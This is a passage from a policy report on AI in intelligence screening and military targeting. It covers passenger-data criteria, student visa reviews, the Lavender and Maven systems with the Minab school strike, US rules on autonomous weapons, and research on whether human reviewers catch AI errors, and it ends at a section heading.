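EPIC argues that intelligence databases are skewed towards Muslims and other marginalised groups, and that models trained on them will reproduce the skew. A low overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a minority makes up 5 per cent of the 60 million people in the worked example, and the system wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, or 15,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 45,000 people from the rest of the population, the overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, but an innocent member of the minority is about six times as likely as anyone else to be flagged.

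Removing sensitive data does not prevent indirect discrimination. A criterion about a particular route or travel agency can single out an ethnic group without mentioning it, which is why the court's ban on such discrimination matters. In its 2020 review, the European Commission reported that the passenger units' systems filtered out sensitive data, and concluded that nobody could design criteria based on ethnicity or religion. But the filtering also makes indirect discrimination harder to detect, because a unit cannot compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to them. An outside auditor could run that comparison on a small sample, using information from volunteers.

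Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find these errors. EPIC describes a "double black box", an opaque model used by an agency that does not explain itself. Agencies have a good reason to hide their exact criteria, since a smuggler who knew that cash bookings attracted attention would use a card. But they could publish how often reviewers reject flags, as the EU did, without helping anyone avoid being flagged.

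The evidence that prediction works is also weak. EPIC calls the benefits of AI in intelligence unsubstantiated and says few if any studies show that software can predict which individuals will commit crimes. The Commission's review relied heavily on success stories from national authorities. In one, preset criteria flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed the person's involvement in a violent extremist organisation. This case shows that the criteria can work, but not how often they do or how many innocent travellers they flagged.

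The Commission acknowledged that its statistics were "not amenable to hard quantitative analysis" and argued that passenger data are usually one piece of evidence among several. Statewatch (2020) called the range of evidence "rather paltry". EDRi (2020), a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that the review lacked information on how many people had complained about false positives.

Nobody can count the attacks that were prevented, but a unit could still test its criteria better. Staff could check 5,000 passengers flagged by the criteria and 5,000 chosen at random from the same flights, without knowing which were which. If they found grounds for suspicion equally often in both groups, the criteria would be useless. The test would need legal authority because it would intrude on 5,000 randomly chosen people, but untested criteria intrude on far more.

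### The 2025 student visa reviews

Being flagged can seriously harm someone even if it doesn't lead to a criminal charge. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Privacy International treats the use of AI as reported rather than confirmed. It remains unclear which software the department used, how many people it flagged and how often it was wrong.

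The penalties are much better established. The department revoked the visas of students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests or written in support of them, and immigration officers detained several. US law lets the secretary of state revoke a visa at any time, with very limited review by the courts. The government does not have to prove a crime, so a flag based on weak evidence can have serious consequences.

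In September 2025, after a trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, federal judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech. Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. An official had testified that analysts worked through about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The case therefore established more about human analysts using a private group's list than about AI, and the ruling did not depend on how the government had found its targets.

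The court objected to penalising people for lawful speech, so more accurate software would not have prevented that violation. If officials define support for terrorism to include an opinion article criticising Israel, a system that flags such an article has not produced a false positive by their definition.

A separate operation that spring better shows what happens when officials act on automated matches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a federal crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. The search was for criminal records and did not involve terrorism or social media. ICE then ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status, including those of students whose charges had been dropped or who had committed only minor traffic offences. Students sued across the country, and judges issued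 dozens of temporary orders in their favour. In late April the government began restoring the records, but some students had already left the country.

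## Choosing and approving military targets

Nobody can reverse an air strike, so the checks on a military target have to work before anyone fires. Armed forces use different names for the steps, and a unit under attack may rush through them in minutes, but a planned strike usually goes through the six below.

### From data to strike

| Step | What AI can do | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out vehicles, buildings and phones in video, images and signals | Distinction: tell fighters and military objects from civilians |
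| Nomination | Link and rank detections, then propose a target | Distinction |
| Verification | Find other evidence about the target | Precautions: do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military |
| Legal review | Summarise the file and estimate civilian harm | Distinction, precautions and proportionality |
| Approval | Recommend a weapon and a time | Precautions in choosing the weapon and time, then proportionality |
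| Damage assessment | Compare images from before and after | Investigate possible violations and correct errors before the next attack |

Suppose the hired van from the invented case turns up in a country where the state is fighting the armed group. Software that analyses drone video detects the van outside the same warehouse on six nights. A second program finds that two phones belonging to known members of the group have been there too, and nominates the warehouse as a weapons store.

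A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. Nobody has seen a weapon at this building, so the analyst who verifies its nomination needs evidence that the software did not use. Only watching the same video again would repeat any mistake in it. A more recent photograph shows washing on the roof, which suggests that families live upstairs.

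A military lawyer then advises the commander, who makes the decision. If eight people sleep in the building but only two are there at noon, the commander must consider attacking at noon, or with a smaller bomb. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be inside at each hour, but the commander must still judge whether two deaths would be excessive compared with destroying 30 rockets that may or may not be there. The duty of precaution continues after approval, so the crew must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the building is not a military target.

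After a strike, software can compare images to show that a roof was destroyed, but the images do not show who was under it. If analysts record every man who died there as a fighter, the target list will look more accurate than it was, and anyone who trains the next model on those records will build the same mistake into it.

### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known allegations about AI in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. The officers said a system called Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli army disputed this in a statement to the *Guardian*.

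| | The officers' accounts | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A machine-learning system that marks people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom the army may attack |
| Who identifies targets | Officers treated the system's output almost as if it were a human decision | Analysts must examine each target independently |
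| How long review took | About 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man | No time given, but analysts must verify that the target meets the definitions in international law |
| Harm to civilians | The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and sometimes over 100 for a commander | The army assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target |

The army also said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 public lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that started from known militants and found other people who resembled them. The speaker added that people made the decisions. In most of its other answers, the army described what its directives require, while the officers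 described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate.

The officers were anonymous, and no outside body has examined the system. The *Guardian*'s report does not corroborate +972's, since both relied on the same six people. The independent evidence on civilian deaths is better. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a militant. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

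According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. A 90 per cent rate would be far better than the 1 per cent in the earlier example of screening a whole population, mainly because militants were much more common in Gaza than plotters are in most countries.

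The 90 per cent figure may still be too high. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would teach the model to look for the wrong people. Another said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. Suppose the system marks 20,000 people at a high threshold, and 5 per cent of them are mistakes. The army then lowers the threshold, which adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, and a quarter of those are mistakes. The error rate for the whole list rises to 14 per cent, but a sample taken before the change would not show the increase.

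A 20-second check that the target is male would catch hardly any of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would also be men. The officers said that those wrongly marked included men who shared a name and nickname with a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The second kind of error attached Daniel Marsh's name to somebody else's number, and an analyst could not find it in 20 seconds.

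Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a team of ten could finish in three days. At half an hour each, the same team would need about 46 weeks of 40 hours. A commander who wants thousands of targets within weeks therefore has to find many more analysts or accept a much weaker check.

Lawyers have mostly focused on how the army used the system. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued in June 2024 that such systems are not unlawful in themselves. In a September 2024 analysis, Human Rights Watch argued that Israel's digital targeting tools relied on incomplete data and crude approximations, and that using them risked violating the rules on distinction and precautions.

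These positions are compatible. The law sets no maximum error rate, and human analysts make mistakes too. But how much verification is feasible depends largely on how much time the attackers have. A soldier under rocket fire may have only seconds. The officers said the army often waited until another program, "Where's Daddy?", showed that a marked man had gone home, and then bombed the house. If that is true, the army could usually have spent more than 20 seconds on verification, and it often chose to attack where the man's family was most likely to be killed with him.

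A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is also difficult to defend. It could restrain officers as an upper limit, provided they still assessed each attack. But if they treated it as permission, they skipped the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage that proportionality requires. The advantage of killing a junior militant varies. It may be large if he is about to fire a missile, and almost nothing if he guards a store once a week.

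### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir. The system combines images, signals and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff turn detections into targets. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that an army corps using Maven aimed to match the pace of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had about 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20.

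The few public figures on Maven's accuracy are less impressive. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old and cover only one kind of object, so they are weak evidence about the current system.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though each approval may have taken longer because many teams worked at once and planners probably prepared much of the list beforehand. But preparing a list early creates a different risk, because a building's use can change between an analyst's verification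 and the attack.

One strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed, while Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School, Pentagon Still Hasn't* (2026) reports more than 150 children and over a dozen teachers killed.

According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

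These accounts conflict less than they may seem to. Suppose a database still listed the school as a military building. Maven could have displayed that entry as its engineers intended, and Palantir could truthfully say that the software had worked. Officers might still have relied on the software too much, trusting the entry more because it appeared in a system that usually gave them good information. Alternatively, a model might have misread an image, which would be a fault in the software. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

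The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause was a database error, target files need an expiry date so that nobody can approve a strike using a two-year-old image. If officers ignored a warning, commanders need a rule that an unresolved warning stops the strike. A better image model would not fix either problem.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information shows otherwise. An honest mistake is not automatically a violation, so the inquiry needs to establish what the officers knew about the building and what they could feasibly have checked.

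The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

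### Why rules for autonomous weapons can miss advice

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review many such systems before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them.

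Under this definition, a drone that searches an area for radars and attacks one by itself is an autonomous weapon. Maven is not, because a person decides whether to strike. Lavender would not be one either, even if every allegation about it were true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened. Yet Lavender may have had more influence over who died than the drone's software would, since the drone's operator at least chooses where and when to send it.

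The law of armed conflict still applies to every strike, and the commander remains responsible for each one. But the directive's senior reviews and testing standards do not apply to software that only gives advice, so officers may receive such software without anyone having tested how often they catch its mistakes.

The House Armed Services Committee tried to close this gap in its version of the annual defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, because lawmakers worried about AI-generated target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

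A rule requiring senior officials to review all mission-planning software could also be too broad, because mission planning includes calculating fuel and choosing refuelling stops. Officials who had to review the software for those tasks would have less time for the software that proposes targets. A narrower rule could cover any system that nominates people or places for attack, ranks them or estimates how many civilians would die.

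### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition.

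The United States defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship under attack from 20 missiles may have to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot, so the captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the defences on. The ship could be sunk if the law required a person to approve every shot, but a law that required only the captain's level of judgment would leave the families above the warehouse in the earlier example almost unprotected.

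The objection is that a standard that varies this much is hard to violate. If a general approves a target list and junior officers then accept each entry in seconds, the Pentagon could argue that the general's approval supplied the appropriate judgment. The directive sets no minimum that a lawyer could cite to dispute this.

Congress could keep the flexibility and still set minimum requirements for particular situations. For a planned attack on a building, it could require the reviewer to see an image less than a week old, consult one source that the software had not used, and record a reason for approving the target. These requirements would not apply to defence against incoming missiles.

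### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as the committee's first attempt to regulate the field, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models.

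The framework largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. The framework also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The full committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). All nine opponents were Democrats, and three of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, had introduced AI bills. The vote was on the whole $1.15 trillion defence bill, so it does not show what they thought of the AI rules.

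The framework repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, and the system must give them enough data to do so. For an armed drone, the data might be its position and what its sensors have identified. An officer using Maven would need, for example, the date of the newest image and any evidence that contradicts the recommendation.

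Systems must also include a way for people to intervene or stop them, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. These requirements do little about systems that only give advice. The committee adopted parts of Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give people the power to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force. The bill defines force as physical force against a target, so this power would not apply to a program that only proposes a warehouse as a target. The officer can already reject the proposal, but needs time and a good reason to do so.

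The requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection would apply much better to systems like Maven. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could see which database entry, image and model version had led to the recommendation, and whether anyone had opened a warning. The "logic" may be hard to record, because a neural network's score comes from millions of calculations that nobody can turn into a list of reasons. Investigators could still learn a lot from the inputs, the score and how many seconds the reviewer spent on the file.

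The framework would write the directive's existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, for example by parking military trucks beside a hospital or painting decoys. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the framework and the cut, the office would take on a large new job with a third of its current funding.

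An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are likely to be more common than disasters. If analysts at five bases each notice that the software has nominated a school as a target, and each deletes the entry, nobody learns that the error is recurring. The repository would reveal the pattern if analysts reported these cases and did not expect to be punished for it. A House Armed Services Committee print lists a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

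The draft would also bar autonomous technology and AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Gillibrand would have prohibited. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack could therefore receive a list of targets from software, as long as the president personally made the launch decision. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap.

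According to Bloomberg Law, another prohibition would stop the armed forces from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Its strictness depends on how "appropriate" is defined, so the details on supervision and records matter more than the ban. The draft would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, although the Arms Control Association considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

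The Coons-Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) partly addresses the problem of vagueness by sorting autonomous weapons into two levels, according to how much danger they would pose to human life if they failed to work as designed. This would separate an unarmed target drone from a missile. But systems within the higher level can still need very different checks, as the ship's defences and the bomb on the warehouse do. A system can also work as designed and kill the wrong people, if the designers trained it on bad data or an officer gave it an old target list.

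### The defence bill in December

Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate's version was still a committee draft. That month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to keep strong limits on military AI in the final law.

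The latest text, dated 8 December, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Whether it keeps the Senate framework is unconfirmed. The part on research and testing has no section on human judgment in weapons, but that is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the framework, since the Senate committee had put it elsewhere in its own bill. The House committee had placed its update of the autonomy policy among provisions on cyberspace. Until Congress passes a law that includes the framework, Directive 3000.09 remains the main US rule, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive without asking Congress.

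### Checks before deployment

International law also requires states to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK and Germany must follow this article. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

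The duty to review new weapons and methods of warfare does not clearly cover decision-support software. The better view is that such software becomes part of a method of warfare once an army routinely chooses its targets from the software's list. A government could argue that a program which only displays information is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare, but a state would then have to review a new type of bomb fuse and not the system that proposes which houses to bomb.

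Legal review also works best for things that stay the same. A lawyer can review a type of bomb once, because every bomb of that type should behave the same way. A targeting program changes whenever someone retrains the model, connects it to another database or moves the threshold, as the officers described with Lavender. A review would have to specify which changes require a new one. Lowering the threshold should require one because it can add thousands of people to a list, even though it may take an official only a few seconds.

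The remaining chance for a check comes when the armed forces buy the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They invented two programmes, one with AI and one without, and followed both through the planning phase. They assessed whether the guidance for each document or decision required of officials gave explicit, partial or no support for the needs of AI.

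The pathway handled cybersecurity and delivery in stages well, but it gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it and detecting declines in its performance. Rules on human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the steps that every programme must complete. The core process therefore has no fixed point at which officials must verify that human oversight works, and each programme office must interpret the guidance for itself.

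Lugo and Davis studied documents and an invented programme, so their findings do not show how often real offices skip the check. A careful office could read the supplementary guidance and test its reviewers thoroughly. But an office under pressure to deliver quickly could write the required strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software without ever finding out whether an officer using it would notice a school on the target list.

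The pair recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI and changes to existing programme documents. The test strategy is an obvious place to include a check on oversight. Before approving a targeting system, officials could require a trial in which officers review 200 proposed targets, 20 of them wrong, at the speed they would work in war. If the officers approved 15 of the wrong targets, officials would know that the human check did not work, however accurate the software was on average.

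The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. A framework that assessed only the models would not show whether officers have enough time to check the models' recommendations, because a model can get the same score in the laboratory whether an officer has half an hour or 20 seconds.

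## What a human reviewer needs to catch errors

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person checking the software's result. Staff must review a passenger match before the police act on it, and an officer decides whether to strike a target that Maven proposes. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but seldom on analysts or officers at work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators who use public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of using them responsibly.

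### Four conditions for effective review

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a reviewer can reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer's decision changes what happens. Suppose an analyst must approve Daniel Marsh's name before it goes on a watch list. If she rejects it and the software adds it again the next night from the same phone record, she has very little causal power. Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. In this case, the analyst needs to know when the current phone contract began.

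Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which is hard at the end of a 12-hour shift or in a job so dull that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that she wants to find mistakes, and a manager who judges her by how many names she approves gives her a reason not to look for them.

Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each a reviewer needs, because that depends on the job. A stop button may be enough for someone watching a factory robot, but an analyst who can stop the software will not find the error about Marsh without seeing the phone records.

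In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into questions that an organisation can ask about its own reviewers. Is the relevant information available? Would the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly? Is the reviewer able to act, and is there a workable action to take? The start date of the phone contract might be missing from Marsh's file, hidden on the fourth tab of a screen, or so badly labelled that the analyst mistakes it for the date of the last bill, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

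The framework also separates three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single results, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many results, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An analyst who corrects Marsh's record has fixed one case. Someone has to compare hundreds of corrections to discover that the software regularly mishandles reissued numbers, so analysts need a way to report their corrections.

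Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a stricter standard than whether a person was present. They applied a template based on the framework to four civilian uses of AI. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people sharing responsibility for oversight might each leave the job to the other. The trials showed that the template helps people plan, but did not measure whether reviewers then caught more errors.

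### Tests on cadets and soldiers

A reviewer can fail by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After each answer, the cadet usually received advice, which the experiment said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst that was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could then change the answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same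 task in an earlier survey.

In the easier rounds, anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

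Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not establish that. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is little better than chance. The public had also taken the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure cannot show that distrust was far more common than excessive trust. It counts every unchanged answer as a rejection, and the total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the answer the AI then recommended.

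The design also made the cadets' job easier because they answered before they saw the advice. An officer working through a list of proposed targets sees the recommendation first. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared tools that recommend an answer with tools that help people weigh hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who received a recommendation required less evidence before they accepted a conclusion. Expertise did not prevent this. Someone who requires less evidence will approve more genuine targets but also more innocent people. The two effects can cancel out in an accuracy score, which would then hide the increase in wrongful approvals.

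The experiments closest to real targeting suggest that people distrust AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the main result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. When the system included features that explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force and found that participants did not always take the AI tool's data into account.

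These results are hard to reconcile with the 20-second approvals reported for Lavender, which Kahn and colleagues consider probably misreported. But both the results and the reports could be accurate, because soldiers in an experiment have no commander demanding more targets by the evening. Aversion to AI also does not show that people catch its errors. If soldiers rejected a fifth of the AI's targets regardless of the evidence, they would reject a fifth of the sound targets and a fifth of the mistaken ones, leaving the error rate among the approved targets unchanged.

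Distrusting a system's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

There is less evidence on analysts who work with text. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found only one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive cyber threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones. Ten people are too few to establish a rate, but the result is plausible because a well-written fake may contain nothing that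 gives it away. A reviewer would then have to check it against another source.

### Earlier evidence on trust in AI

The public sample in the West Point study came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because such people know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

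The results fitted that prediction. After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. But the advice was correct only about half the time, so changing an answer less often is not necessarily a sign of better judgment. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

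Given this curve, a short training course, such as an hour's introduction to AI, could make officers more trusting without making them any better at finding mistakes. Skill at the task itself seemed to help people resist advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong.

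### When people and AI do better together

On average, a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two working alone, though officials who promise human oversight often assume the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary within a group. But in the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

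*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments conducted before generative AI was common. On average, humans and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a target.

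The 2024 review also suggests when a human reviewer is worth having. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

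The findings suggest giving reviewers work that they can do better than the software. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments. For example, software could find every building where a suspicious van has parked, and an analyst could find out who lives in them. The findings are not an argument for removing people from targeting. The experiments mostly measured things like accuracy, but a strike on a school is a much worse error than a missed truck. The law also requires attackers to exercise judgment, and they cannot meet that duty with an accuracy score.

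The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone.

### How much review reduces errors

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 sound ones. Of the 92 recommendations approved, 7 are wrong, so the review has lowered the error rate only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The reviewer did better than chance, since rejecting 8 at random would on average have left the rate at 10 per cent. But anyone told that a person had checked every recommendation would probably expect far fewer mistakes.

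The other rows in this table use invented figures to show what might change the result:

| Conditions of review | Wrong ones caught (of 10) | Sound ones rejected (of 90) | Approved | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Original reviewer | 3 | 5 | 92 | 7.6% |
| More time with the same file | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5.6% |
| More time and independent evidence | 8 | 5 | 87 | 2.3% |
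| The same, plus training on the system's usual mistakes | 9 | 2 | 89 | 1.1% |
| Original conditions, plus a warning to be more suspicious | 5 | 25 | 70 | 7.1% |

More time helps a reviewer only if the file contains evidence of the error. An analyst could study Marsh's records for an hour and find that they all agree, because the software drew them from the same old booking. A call to the phone company would settle the matter. But if getting this kind of evidence takes an hour a case, 100 cases need 100 hours, compared with about eight hours at five minutes each.

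Training works best when it is specific to the system being reviewed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors got better at spotting them. An analyst who has seen ten reissued phone numbers will know to check whether the next number has been reissued too. A general warning to be suspicious could produce the result in the last row of the table, where the reviewer rejects 25 sound recommendations and the error rate barely improves.

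Agencies sometimes add a second reviewer. If that person also caught 30 per cent of the errors that reached them, about five of the original ten would remain. But two people who read the same file tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would probably be smaller unless the second reviewer had different evidence.

Harm can also increase even as review improves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates AI's effect on how people respond to recommendations from its effect on the scale and speed of attacks. Suppose a unit used to choose 50 targets a week by hand, and 5 were wrong. With software, it reviews 1,000 a week. If its reviewers had independent evidence and reached the 2.3 per cent error rate in the table, they would approve 870 targets, of which 20 would be wrong. The error rate would fall from 10 to 2.3 per cent, but mistaken strikes would rise from 5 to 20 a week.

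### The case against relying on reviewers

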